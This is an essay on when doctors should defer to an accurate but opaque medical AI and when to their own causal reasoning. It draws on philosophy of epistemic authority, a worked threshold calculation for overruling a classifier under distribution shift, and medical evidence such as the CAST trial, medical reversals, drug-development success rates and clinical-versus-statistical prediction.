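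Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems lack expertise, because expertise requires a relation to understanding that these systems do not have and abilities that they do not show. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the person who has it. They are responding to scholars who think that very accurate AI systems have expertise and authority over humans, who would then be obliged to rely on them. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's bioethics institute, they allow AI at most a weak authority in certain contexts.

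They also say that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. A patient would then have reason to believe the radiologist and the classifier working together, rather than the classifier alone. This is a sensible description of a good hospital, but it is little help to a radiologist who disagrees with the classifier.

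Even if the AI is not an expert, it does not follow that nobody should believe it on the strength of its record. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, defines this kind of authority by a person's favourable relation to goods such as true belief, rational confidence, knowledge or understanding. True belief is on this list alongside understanding, so a source might have authority because it is usually right. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, similarly argues that some AI systems qualify as authorities through their demonstrated reliability and superiority.

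Two papers from 2026 dispute the comparison between AI and human experts. According to that comparison, a user may trust an opaque AI in the same way that a patient reasonably trusts a specialist whose reasoning the patient usually cannot follow. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) argues that it is a mistake to treat experts and AI systems alike as black boxes that non-experts may trust blindly, just because both are opaque to some degree.

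The specialist's reasoning may be opaque to the patient, but other specialists can usually question it, while perhaps nobody can follow a large neural network's computation. This difference supports Boisseau. London points out that doctors' own judgment is opaque, which makes the difference smaller, but a colleague can still ask whether the specialist noticed the patient's heart failure.

In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to Boisseau that the comparison was only ever meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They find Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that AI may be a new kind of thing that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede argues instead that belief in the reliability of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) cannot be reduced to the way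 scientists justify belief in either instruments or experts.

Majszak and Sartori have the stronger argument about belief. People believe a thermometer, which understands nothing, largely because it has been tested against other thermometers. *Of Opaque Oracles* makes the point with AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper argues that scientists can rely on AlphaFold2 without trusting a person who understands it, if tests have established its reliability. It offers this as a counterexample to some philosophers' view that scientists can rely on something opaque only through such trust.

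The argument from expertise still shows that a success rate does not replace the other things an expert provides. An X-ray classifier cannot flag that a patient's heart failure makes the usual reading unsafe unless its developers built it to do so. The radiologist therefore has a reason to look for such exceptions. If there is no sign of one, Ferrario and colleagues' argument gives no reason to think the label is less likely to be true.

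Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that the use of opaque AI undermines doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high. Even if they are right, a doctor who does not know that a patient has pneumonia may still have good reason to think it probable, and doctors often have to act on probabilities. Their objection is also to the system's opacity, so a better theory of pneumonia might not answer it.

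### How doctors use a prediction

A correct label does not help a patient if the doctor ignores it or draws the wrong conclusion from it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) build on this point in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, a defence of systems whose workings a person can follow. They answer London's charge of "lethal prejudice" by arguing that a blanket preference for accuracy could also be lethal.

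They accept London's point that doctors already use drugs they cannot explain, and they don't want to ban opaque systems. But they argue that accurate predictions don't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors may misread probabilities or see patterns in noise, and because insurers, courts and hospital routines also affect whether a prediction helps. In 2023, they found little evidence that even the most accurate medical AI systems benefited patients.

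Doctors may also refuse to use a system. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it do well, when following it would improve their results. Hatherley and colleagues cite research that finds this mostly among users who are experts in the field, have seen the system make a mistake, or find it opaque. A radiologist using an opaque classifier could meet all three conditions.

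In the earlier track-record example, a person who overruled the better source in a random half of their disagreements got 850 of 1,000 questions right. Suppose that person is a doctor, and the hospital replaces the 90% accurate source with an interpretable system that is right only 87% of the time, again with unrelated errors. If the doctor follows the new system in nine out of ten disagreements, the doctor gets about 863 questions right. The less accurate system leads to better results because the doctor follows it more often.

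The calculation assumes that interpretability makes the doctor that much more willing to follow the system. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that this may happen in some cases, and they cite no trial in which patients did better with the less accurate system. A hospital could also train its doctors to overrule the accurate system less often, which London would presumably prefer. London also warns that a doctor who can read a model may mistake its correlations for causes and act on them, for example by taking patients off insulin because insulin use predicts kidney disease.

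Hatherley and colleagues argue that explanations added to an opaque system afterwards are a poor substitute for interpretability. Software might highlight the part of a scan that most influenced a high-risk label, but this gives a doctor little reason to accept the label, particularly if the doctor disagrees with it. For example, a radiologist who sees no patch in the left lung learns nothing about the patient from a coloured square over that lung. They also report that some doctors don't need a system to be very accurate. In one study, some participants thought the AI should be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for the pathologist to judge.

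This is mainly an argument about what developers should build and hospitals should buy. If radiologists overrule a good classifier out of aversion, the hospital has a reason to give them a system they will use, but the radiologists have no new reason to think the classifier is wrong. The argument also supports understanding the model, which is different from understanding the disease. A doctor deciding what to do needs both. Even if she can see that a low risk score rests on asthma, she needs to know that patients with asthma did well because they received intensive care to see why the score is a bad reason to send the patient home.

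### Understanding as a goal in itself

People can want to understand something even when they don't doubt that it is true. In a February 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, the Fields medalist Terence Tao complained that AI tools are like a helicopter that drops people at a site, so they miss the benefits of the journey. *No, AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* quotes a passage from the interview in which Tao said that reaching the destination was only part of the value of solving a problem.

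The difference between this goal and the question of belief is clearer in mathematics than in medicine. Once a computer has checked a proof step by step, a mathematician has excellent reason to believe the theorem but may still have no idea why it is true. Theorems have no causes, so understanding here means grasping the ideas that make the theorem true. Solving more problems would not address Tao's complaint, but the complaint is no reason to doubt the solutions.

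A patient with a cough wants a correct diagnosis and the right treatment, but a scientist who studies why some pneumonia patients suddenly get worse wants an explanation. A system that perfectly predicted which patients would get worse would not explain why they did. The scientist could be disappointed with the system and still believe all its predictions.

In the long run, though, the two are connected. People could recognise the asthma rule as dangerous because they already knew from medicine what asthma does to the lungs. If doctors stopped learning such things because the systems' records were so good, they would be less likely to notice the next dangerous rule before patients died because of it.

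## The case for weighing both

People who want to weigh both grounds would tell the radiologist to treat the pneumonia label as strong evidence, because of the classifier's record, and then to ask whether anything else about the patient outweighs it. The objection from the track-record argument is that mixing in weaker judgment can add errors. Philosophers first had this dispute about human authorities such as doctors and teachers, and many of the arguments about AI come from that earlier debate.

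### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Under preemption, an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that people should believe this way when they conscientiously judge that following the authority is more likely to lead them to the truth than working the question out themselves. They don't have to forget their other reasons. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may know he is late, but he does not weigh that against the law.

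On the rival total evidence view, an authority's judgment is one reason among others, though often the strongest. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, compares experts to expert witnesses, who advise a jury but do not dictate its verdict. Suppose a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should refuse, but it is hard to see how a patient who gives no weight to any other reason could recognise the advice as absurd. Zagzebski answers that such advice can lead the patient to stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that a patient who checks the advice against background knowledge to see whether the doctor still deserves that status is already weighing evidence.

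Lackey also thinks the track-record argument proves less than it seems to. Zagzebski cited experiments in which a light flashed green 75% of the time and red otherwise. People guessed green about three quarters of the time, which makes them right on about 63% of flashes. Rats always chose green and were right on 75%. Lackey points out that the people could have matched the rats without setting any reasons aside, by giving the stronger evidence enough weight to decide every guess. Lackey thinks people could do even better by following an authority except when they are certain that it is wrong.

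Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, and may be sure an expert is wrong only because they know so little about the subject. This is a good reply for laypeople, but it is weaker for a radiologist, who knows a great deal about pneumonia. Hexsel defends preemption only for laypeople who face an expert.

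Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives an argument for preemption that does not depend on track records. An expert has usually considered all of a layperson's evidence and is better at judging it. A layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict therefore risks counting it twice, and will end up at least slightly more or less confident than the expert, which is probably a mistake. Grundmann compares the layperson's reasons to the look of an object under red light. Once someone knows about the light, the object's red appearance is no longer evidence that it is red, however vivid it is.

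Grundmann accepts that any evidence the expert may have missed keeps its weight. Jäger doubts that people can generally assume an authority has missed nothing, and retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński about learning to fly. Bocheński had carefully calculated a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, without giving a reason. The instructor knew the journey by heart, but Bocheński could not tell whether the instructor had considered the points behind the calculation.

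Preemption also has the odd result that a person should be no more confident when their own reasons support the authority's verdict, a problem Jäger raised in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Jäger's later survey describes Katherine Dormandy's argument that a person's own good reason and an authority's verdict can together support a belief better than the verdict alone. In the earlier example, the source is right 90% of the time and the person is right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 740 of 1,000 questions and are right on 720 of those, or 97%. A person who ignored their own reasons would be only 90% confident. The gain is smaller if both rely on the same evidence, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

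Critics of preemption disagree about whether it is ever right. Jäger and Dormandy allow that it can be the right response for someone who has no idea about a question and knows that the authority is highly reliable. Lackey holds that people should always treat an expert's word as evidence to weigh.

The classifier had only the image, but the radiologist may also know the patient's history, and even Grundmann would agree with the total evidence view that the radiologist can use it. The two views disagree about the image, which the classifier also had. The total evidence view still gives the radiologist's own reading of the image some weight, while Grundmann's view gives it none if the classifier is an authority in his sense.

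### Lange's rule for AI

Lange argues that the usual objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI. Users who know that a system has an excellent record may assume that its predictions already reflect their reasons. A human expert sometimes hesitates or makes a visible slip in reasoning, which warns the listener, but a classifier's wrong labels usually look like its right ones. A doctor who defers to an opaque label also gives up their own reasoning without getting any other reasoning to replace it.

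Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view for AI. Users should by default defer to a system with a well-established advantage over them, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the area in which developers validated the system.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors.
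- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange expects this rule to preserve doctors' skills, because they have to keep looking for exceptions. He thinks few current systems have earned default deference. Narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a way to question strange results.

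In practice, Lange's rule is similar to preemption with a list of exceptions, although Lange presents it as an alternative. If none of the four situations applies, the radiologist accepts the label regardless of their own reading of the image. Lange describes an AI's output as a reason that users should combine with their own, which suggests that a strong enough reason could outweigh it in any situation, but the rule has no step at which this could happen. *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* (Lange, 2026) comes closer to real weighing, because it makes the weight of a chatbot's output proportional to its demonstrated reliability and dependent on the context.

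### Does a causal objection count?

The radiologist objects that the white patch is missing. Whether Lange's rule lets the radiologist act on this objection depends on which of the four situations the objection could fall under.

The patient is an ordinary adult with a cough, so this is not a case of domain mismatch. But causal understanding can help people notice a mismatch, as it would if the hospital started using the classifier in a heart clinic.

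A single conflict with medical theory is also weak evidence that the classifier is unreliable. If the radiologist had kept a list of such conflicts, and CT scans had shown that the classifier was usually wrong in them, the list would be evidence of a recurring error. Without the scans, it would show only that the classifier and the theory often disagree.

The radiologist also does not count as a conflicting authority if the classifier has clearly done better on similar cases. Several radiologists together might count as one. If three radiologists were each right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But radiologists learn from similar textbooks and look at the same image, so their errors are probably related, which would make the majority right less often.

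The remaining case is novel evidence, which could make the rule useless. As far as anyone can tell, the classifier does not reason about fluid and air in the lungs. If a reason counts as novel whenever the AI did not use it, then every causal objection is novel. The radiologist disagrees with the label because of such an objection, so the rule would amount to "defer unless you disagree", and the classifier's record would never change the radiologist's mind.

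An obvious way to prevent this is to count only facts that were not in the AI's input. That would exclude the missing patch, because the classifier had the whole image. It would still allow a note in the patient's file about an old lung operation, which could explain a shadow that looks like pneumonia.

This restriction is slightly too strict, because a classifier can have the right evidence and still not use it. A network that relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image may make almost no use of the lungs. People can usually assume that a human expert looked at the relevant evidence, because experts are trained to do so, but they have to judge an opaque classifier mainly by its record. The radiologist should therefore be able to object that the label rests on a shortcut, but needs some sign of a shortcut besides disagreeing with the label.

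A useful test is whether the radiologist would have had the same worry if the classifier had given the expected answer. An unfamiliar scanner or a marker in the corner would be a reason for doubt either way. "There is no white patch" fails the test because it is just the radiologist's own answer to whether the patient has pneumonia, not a reason to think the classifier's record doesn't apply to this patient.

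With this test, Lange's rule does not collapse. But the radiologist's own answer is still evidence, even if it does not justify an exception to the rule, and a total evidence view should give it some weight. Lange also does not say how strong the evidence for an exception must be, or what to believe once deference ends. For simple cases, a calculation can answer these questions.

### A calculation for yes-or-no questions

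Suppose the question is whether a patient has pneumonia, and both answers are equally likely before anyone looks at the image. The calculation uses four quantities:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy under the conditions in which developers validated it.
- *b* is its accuracy after a damaging shift, such as a change of scanner that makes its labels unreliable.
- *s* is the chance that the present case is a shifted one, estimated before anyone knows whether the AI and the expert agree.
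- *e* is the expert's accuracy on questions of this kind.

The AI's overall chance of being right is then (1 − *s*)*a* + *sb*. If the AI and the expert make their errors independently, and each is equally accurate on sick and healthy patients, the radiologist should follow the AI in a disagreement when

(1 − *s*)*a* + *sb* > *e*.

As in the track-record argument, the source that is more accurate overall is right in most of the disagreements. If *a* is greater than *b*, rearranging the inequality gives the largest chance of a shift at which it still makes sense to follow the AI:

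*s* < (*a* − *e*) / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time in validated conditions and 50% of the time after a shift, which is no better than guessing. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time in both. The radiologist should then follow the AI unless the chance of a shift is more than (0.95 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.50), or one third.

If the chance of a shift is 10%, then 1,000 cases would on average divide as follows:

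| | Ordinary cases | Shifted cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 684 | 40 | 724 |
| Only the AI right | 171 | 10 | 181 |
| Only the expert right | 36 | 40 | 76 |
| Both wrong | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The AI and the expert disagree in 257 cases, and the AI is right in 181 of them, or about 70%. That is much lower than the AI's 95% accuracy in validated conditions, so a radiologist who accepts the AI's label should be much less confident in it than the record alone would justify.

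Of the 257 disagreements, 50 are shifted cases, so a disagreement raises the chance of a shift from 10% to about 19%. This happens because the AI and the expert disagree in half of the shifted cases but only 23% of the ordinary ones. The radiologist is right to treat the disagreement as a warning, but in this example the warning is too weak to justify overruling the AI.

Putting the 19% back into the formula as a new value of *s* would count the disagreement twice, because the formula already accounts for it. A radiologist who instead estimates the chance of a shift after seeing the disagreement should compare that estimate with a higher threshold, about 52% in this example.

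By the same calculation, a causal objection justifies overruling the AI only if it raises *s* from 10% to more than a third, which means raising the odds of a shift from 1:9 to more than 1:2. The fact the radiologist cites must therefore be more than 4.5 times as common in shifted cases as in ordinary ones. If an unfamiliar scanner is present in 40% of shifted cases and 5% of ordinary ones, it raises *s* to about 47%, and the radiologist should overrule the AI. A fact present in 20% of shifted cases and 10% of ordinary ones would raise *s* only to about 18%, so the radiologist should still follow the AI.

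Causal understanding can also affect *e*, which is the expert's accuracy on the kind of judgment in question and may be much higher than the expert's average. If a classifier reports pneumonia in the left lung of a patient whose left lung has been removed, the radiologist can be more than 99% sure that the report is wrong. No value of *s* would then favour the AI, because *e* is greater than *a*. The radiologist should not be as sure that a faint shadow is harmless, even if he or she uses the same physics to support that judgment.

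### Assumptions behind the calculation

The AI and the expert may share errors, for example because developers trained the AI on experts' labels, or because some infections barely show on an X-ray. Shared errors don't change the threshold, since the AI still has 105 more correct answers than the expert in every 1,000 cases. But if both were wrong in 69 cases instead of 19, the AI would be right in 131 of 157 disagreements, or 83%, and the answers they agreed on would be right 92% of the time instead of 97%. A hospital that treats the radiologist's agreement as an independent check may therefore be too confident in the result.

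An expert's accuracy may also fall after a shift. If a new virus causes a pneumonia that looks unlike the familiar kinds, the radiologist's experience could mislead as badly as the classifier's training. Let *f* be the expert's accuracy in shifted cases. As long as *f* is greater than *b*, the threshold becomes

*s* < (*a* − *e*) / ((*a* − *e*) + (*f* − *b*)).

If a shift lowers the expert's accuracy from 80% to 65%, the threshold for switching to the expert rises from a third to a half. If the expert does no better than the AI after a shift, there is no reason to switch, however likely a shift is. So to justify overruling the AI, the radiologist needs reason to think both that the AI is working in unfamiliar conditions and that human judgment will do better there.

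The assumption that both answers start out equally likely matters a great deal in screening. Suppose only 2% of the people X-rayed have pneumonia, and the accuracies and the 10% chance of a shift are the same as before. If the AI reports pneumonia and the expert reports none, the AI is right only about 5% of the time. It is more accurate than the expert overall, but the low prevalence of pneumonia outweighs that advantage.

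One error may also do more harm than the other. In the example of the unfamiliar scanner, the AI is right in about 41% of disagreements, so if it reports pneumonia and the radiologist disagrees, the radiologist should believe that the patient probably doesn't have it. But suppose leaving pneumonia untreated is four times as bad as treating a patient who doesn't have it. Treatment is then worthwhile whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 20%. The radiologist could reasonably disbelieve the AI's report and still recommend antibiotics or order a CT scan.

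The hardest quantity to estimate is *s*, because hospitals rarely know which of their past cases were shifted. A radiologist who already disagrees with the AI may also be tempted to set *s* high enough to justify the disagreement. The threshold also depends on how accurate the AI is after a shift. In the example, the threshold is 60% if accuracy falls only to 70%, but 20% if a shortcut starts to indicate the wrong answer and accuracy falls to 20%.

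A hospital can avoid part of the problem by auditing the AI in routine use. If the audit includes shifted cases in their usual proportion, it measures the AI's overall accuracy directly, so the hospital does not have to estimate *s* and *b* separately for a typical patient. In the example, the audit would show an accuracy of about 90.5%, compared with the expert's 80%. Subtracting a further allowance for shift would count the AI's failures in shifted cases twice.

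An audit helps less with an unusual patient. The hospital could decide in advance which circumstances, such as a new scanner or an age group missing from the validation tests, call for a higher value of *s*, so that radiologists could not adjust it to suit their own answers. But there will often be too few past cases to calculate the value. Somebody then has to judge from what they know about the disease and the equipment whether the difference is likely to matter, and the result will be only as reliable as that judgment.

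## How reliable expert causal reasoning is

Researchers can score experts' causal reasoning against outcomes, just as they score an AI's predictions. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where randomised trials have tested many treatments that should work in theory. Decades of studies have also compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and newer studies look at what happens when experts overrule an AI.

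### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Echt, Liebson and colleagues note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991) that these beats are a risk factor for sudden death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. It seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to prevent deaths, because they suppress extra beats, and an extra beat can set off a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping.

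The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 centres began randomly assigning patients to a placebo or one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) in June 1987, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received what. Every patient had first tried the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed entered the comparison, so the trial tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

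In April 1989 the organisers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many of the patients taking them were dying. According to the final count in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on either drug had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
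| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs killed about one in every 21 patients who took them, and most of these deaths were of the kind the drugs were meant to prevent. In a follow-up trial of moricizine, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on the drug, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

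Both premises of the argument were true: extra heartbeats do predict death after a heart attack, and the drugs do suppress them. But the conclusion also assumed that the extra beats helped cause the deaths and were not just a sign of a damaged heart, and that the drugs had no other fatal effects. Doctors had no direct evidence for either assumption. When the trial ended, its investigators still could not explain how the drugs had caused the additional deaths.

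Doctors also had to decide which other patients the result applied to. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that they applied it too broadly. CAST studied people who had had a heart attack, most of them recently, at a time when few patients had their blocked arteries reopened. Guidelines later warned against giving flecainide and similar drugs to people with quite different heart conditions, even though there were no relevant data. A trial result also has a limited range of application, and determining that range takes some causal judgment.

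### Reversed medical practices

CAST is famous because its result was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how often such reasoning fails. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered 15 years of two leading journals and seven years of a third, and found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice. It counted a trial as a reversal if the trial found that a practice already in use was no better than an older or lesser standard of care, unless a systematic review contradicted the trial. Of the 3,017 trials, 396 were reversals.

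That is 13% of the trials, the figure usually quoted. But 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which nobody could reverse because doctors had not yet adopted them. Of the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% were reversals. A similar count for cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

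Some of the reversed practices had a persuasive mechanism behind them. When paramedics give chest compressions to someone whose heart has stopped, the compressions become slower and shallower over time, so a machine that never tires ought to save more lives. In a trial, 5.8% of patients treated with the machine survived to leave hospital, compared with 9.9% of those treated by hand. That difference could be due to chance, but significantly fewer of the patients treated with the machine recovered good brain function.

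Doctors also reasoned that when bowel cancer had spread to the liver, infusing chemotherapy into the liver's artery would give the tumours a higher dose. Patients treated this way lived for a median of 14.7 months, compared with 14.8 months for patients who received the drug through a vein. A later review of the evidence found that tumours did respond better to the infusion, but patients lived no longer. As in CAST, doctors had correctly predicted an intermediate effect of the treatment but not its effect on survival.

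The 24% and 13% figures do not measure how often causal reasoning fails in medicine. Researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the 396 reversals, and the rest had an inconclusive review or none. Many of the practices were based on observational studies or habit, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues do not separate these from the ones based on a mechanism. The number of reversals does show that wide acceptance among doctors is not strong evidence that a treatment works.

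### Why new drugs fail

Drug development is a tougher test of causal reasoning, because a company has to commit before it knows the result. It usually picks a target, such as a protein, because its scientists think blocking or boosting the target will change the course of a disease. Phase I trials mainly check whether the drug is safe, Phase II trials look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients.

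Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 programmes, each a drug paired with a disease, from 2014 to 2023. About 47% of programmes passed Phase I, 28% of those passed Phase II, 55% of those passed Phase III, and regulators approved 92% of those. Together, these rates give a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates have not changed since the previous year.

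Drug success rates have not improved much in the long run either. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, combined 25 publications and found an average failure rate of about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. Biologists learned a great deal about disease over those decades, which may have helped companies attempt harder diseases but did not make a typical drug more likely to succeed.

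However, a drug can fail even when the theory behind it is right. The molecule may be toxic, or too little of it may reach the diseased tissue. A company may also drop a promising drug after a merger or because a competitor developed one first. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biological reasons, but that category includes toxicity and poor absorption as well as drugs that reached their target and did not help the patient. Several of these researchers work for organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, and they use the figure to argue that animal tests predict human results badly.

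Business reasons play a larger role in other counts. Epistemic AI (2026), a company that sells software to drug developers, examined 3,180 Phase II and III trials that sponsors ended early between 2013 and 2023. The rate of early endings rose from 11% to 22%, and the most common reasons were strategic and commercial. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify the stated reasons for stopping 28,561 trials. About 37% stopped because they had recruited too few patients, only 7.6% because the treatment did not seem to be working, and 3.4% because of safety.

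These last figures understate how often theories fail, because they cover only trials that stopped early and leave out those that ran to their planned end and found no benefit. Sponsors may also not give their full reasons for stopping a trial. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues were surprised to find that trials stopped for lack of patients had weaker genetic evidence behind them than other trials, and they suspect that some sponsors had lost confidence in the theory. Trials stopped by the COVID-19 pandemic, which had nothing to do with the merits of the drug, did not have weaker genetic evidence.

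Trial results for drugs designed with AI help to distinguish problems with a molecule from problems with the theory of disease behind it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) discusses an analysis in which 80–90% of such drugs passed Phase I, well above the historical average, but only about 40% passed Phase II, close to the historical average. The paper explains that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. Roland found the same pattern at small companies, where 75% of programmes using AI passed Phase I but their Phase II success rate was no better than that of similar programmes without AI. Both samples are small. In most of the programmes Roland describes, AI designed a molecule for an already known target, so Phase II was still largely testing human ideas about the disease.

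### Drugs with genetic support

Almost any molecule chosen at random would fail, so a success rate of 6.7% does not prove that causal reasoning about disease is nearly useless. Comparing drugs with stronger and weaker causal evidence behind them is more useful.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, made that comparison. They took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a database of development programmes since 2000. They then looked for evidence that variants of the gene for that target affect people's risk of the same disease or a very similar one. About 7% of the pairs had such genetic support. For each phase, they calculated

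relative success = (X₁ / N₁) / (X₀ / N₀)

where N₁ is the number of supported pairs that entered the phase and X₁ is the number that went on to the next one. N₀ and X₀ are the same counts for unsupported pairs. Multiplying the ratios for the successive phases gives the relative success from Phase I to launch, which was 2.6. A programme with genetic support was 2.6 times as likely to end in an approved drug.

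The details suggest that the evidence helps because of its causal content. Support from diseases caused by a single gene, where researchers can be most confident which gene is responsible, gave a ratio of 3.7. For common diseases, the ratio rose with researchers' confidence that they had found the right gene, but did not depend on the size of the gene's effect. In most areas of medicine, genetic support helped more in Phases II and III, where researchers find out if a theory is wrong, than in Phase I. Consistent with this, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that trials stopped because the drug did not seem to work were especially likely to lack genetic support.

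The main weakness of Minikel and colleagues' study is that it was retrospective. Scientists discovered most of the genetic evidence after the drug programmes had begun, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that earlier studies of this kind leave it unclear how much a company would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) partly addressed this by checking whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that it did for single-gene diseases.

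Most drugs fail even when good causal evidence supports them. Combining the ratio of 2.6 with Chancellor's overall rate gives a success rate of very roughly 16% with genetic support and 6% without it. Knowing a gene's role in a disease also often doesn't lead to a drug. Of 19 genes that cause single-gene forms of diabetes, four are targets of approved drugs for type 2 diabetes. Of 217 genes that large population studies had linked to type 2 diabetes by 2020, only one additional gene is a target of such a drug.

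Genetic evidence is also unusual causal evidence because it comes from outcomes in people. Someone born with a less active version of a gene has lived with something like the drug's effect since birth, and researchers can see whether that person gets the disease. The argument behind CAST had no such check on its crucial step. This contrast is a reason to trust causal reasoning whose steps researchers have tested, but much less of a reason to trust a mechanism that merely sounds right.

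### Semmelweis's figures

Demanding a satisfactory mechanism can also lead experts to reject a treatment that works. Semmelweis's handwashing is the standard example, and *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (Stang, Standl and Poole, 2022) recalculates the death rates from his records. The Vienna hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. In the doctors' clinic, 2,117 of 18,793 women (11.3%) died between July 1840 and October 1846. After handwashing with chlorine began, 122 of 6,189 (2.0%) died. In 1848, the only full calendar year of handwashing under Semmelweis, 1.3% died in each clinic.

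Stang and colleagues also looked for flaws in the data. Before the change, the doctors' clinic had sometimes transferred sick women to other wards, where their deaths did not count in its figures. If such transfers had secretly continued, they could have made handwashing look more effective than it was. But to hide a death rate as high as that of 1846, the clinic would have had to transfer another 360 dying women in 1848, eight times the number of deaths it recorded. Chance is also a poor explanation, because at the old rate about 400 of that year's 3,556 patients would have died, and only 45 did.

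The doctors who rejected Semmelweis's idea in 1848 had weaker evidence. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) explain in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* that the early reports covered only the last seven months of 1847, when the death rate was 3.0%. A misprint made the rate for the first five months look like 5.6% when it was probably 7.8%. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, attributed the difference to natural variation. Carl Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, made a similar complaint and added that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient.

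Semmelweis offered a mechanism, matter carried from corpses, but his critics did not find it credible. Lynøe and colleagues think that doctors influenced by modern ideas of evidence would have accepted the results if he had presented handwashing as a "black box procedure", without any theory. Many doctors adopted handwashing while rejecting his explanation.

Semmelweis got his record by thinking about causes, so the case is not simply one of a record defeating a theory. His colleague's death after the autopsy had led him to suspect that corpses were a source of the disease. In October 1847 a group of women died after doctors had examined a patient with an infected cancer of the womb, and Semmelweis concluded that living patients could also be a source. He had staff wash between examinations, and the death rate fell further. His causal idea was crude, but he kept changing it to fit the deaths,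 whereas Levy used a theory to explain them away.

### Clinicians and formulas

Treatments test whether experts can predict the effect of an intervention. The radiologist has to predict something about a patient without an intervention, and the classic evidence on that kind of prediction comes from psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a simple formula, which might just add up a few facts about a person with fixed weights. The outcomes included students' grades, parolees' return to crime and patients' recovery from mental illness. In all but one of the studies, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

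In one of these studies, counsellors at an American university predicted the grades of new students. They interviewed each student and could see school grades, several test results and a personal statement. A formula that used only school grades and one test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. The counsellors presumably had some understanding of why students fail, but they did not combine their information consistently.

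William Grove, David Zald and colleagues (2000) updated the comparison in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. They were clearly better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and clearly worse in eight. More experienced experts did not do noticeably better against the formulas, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

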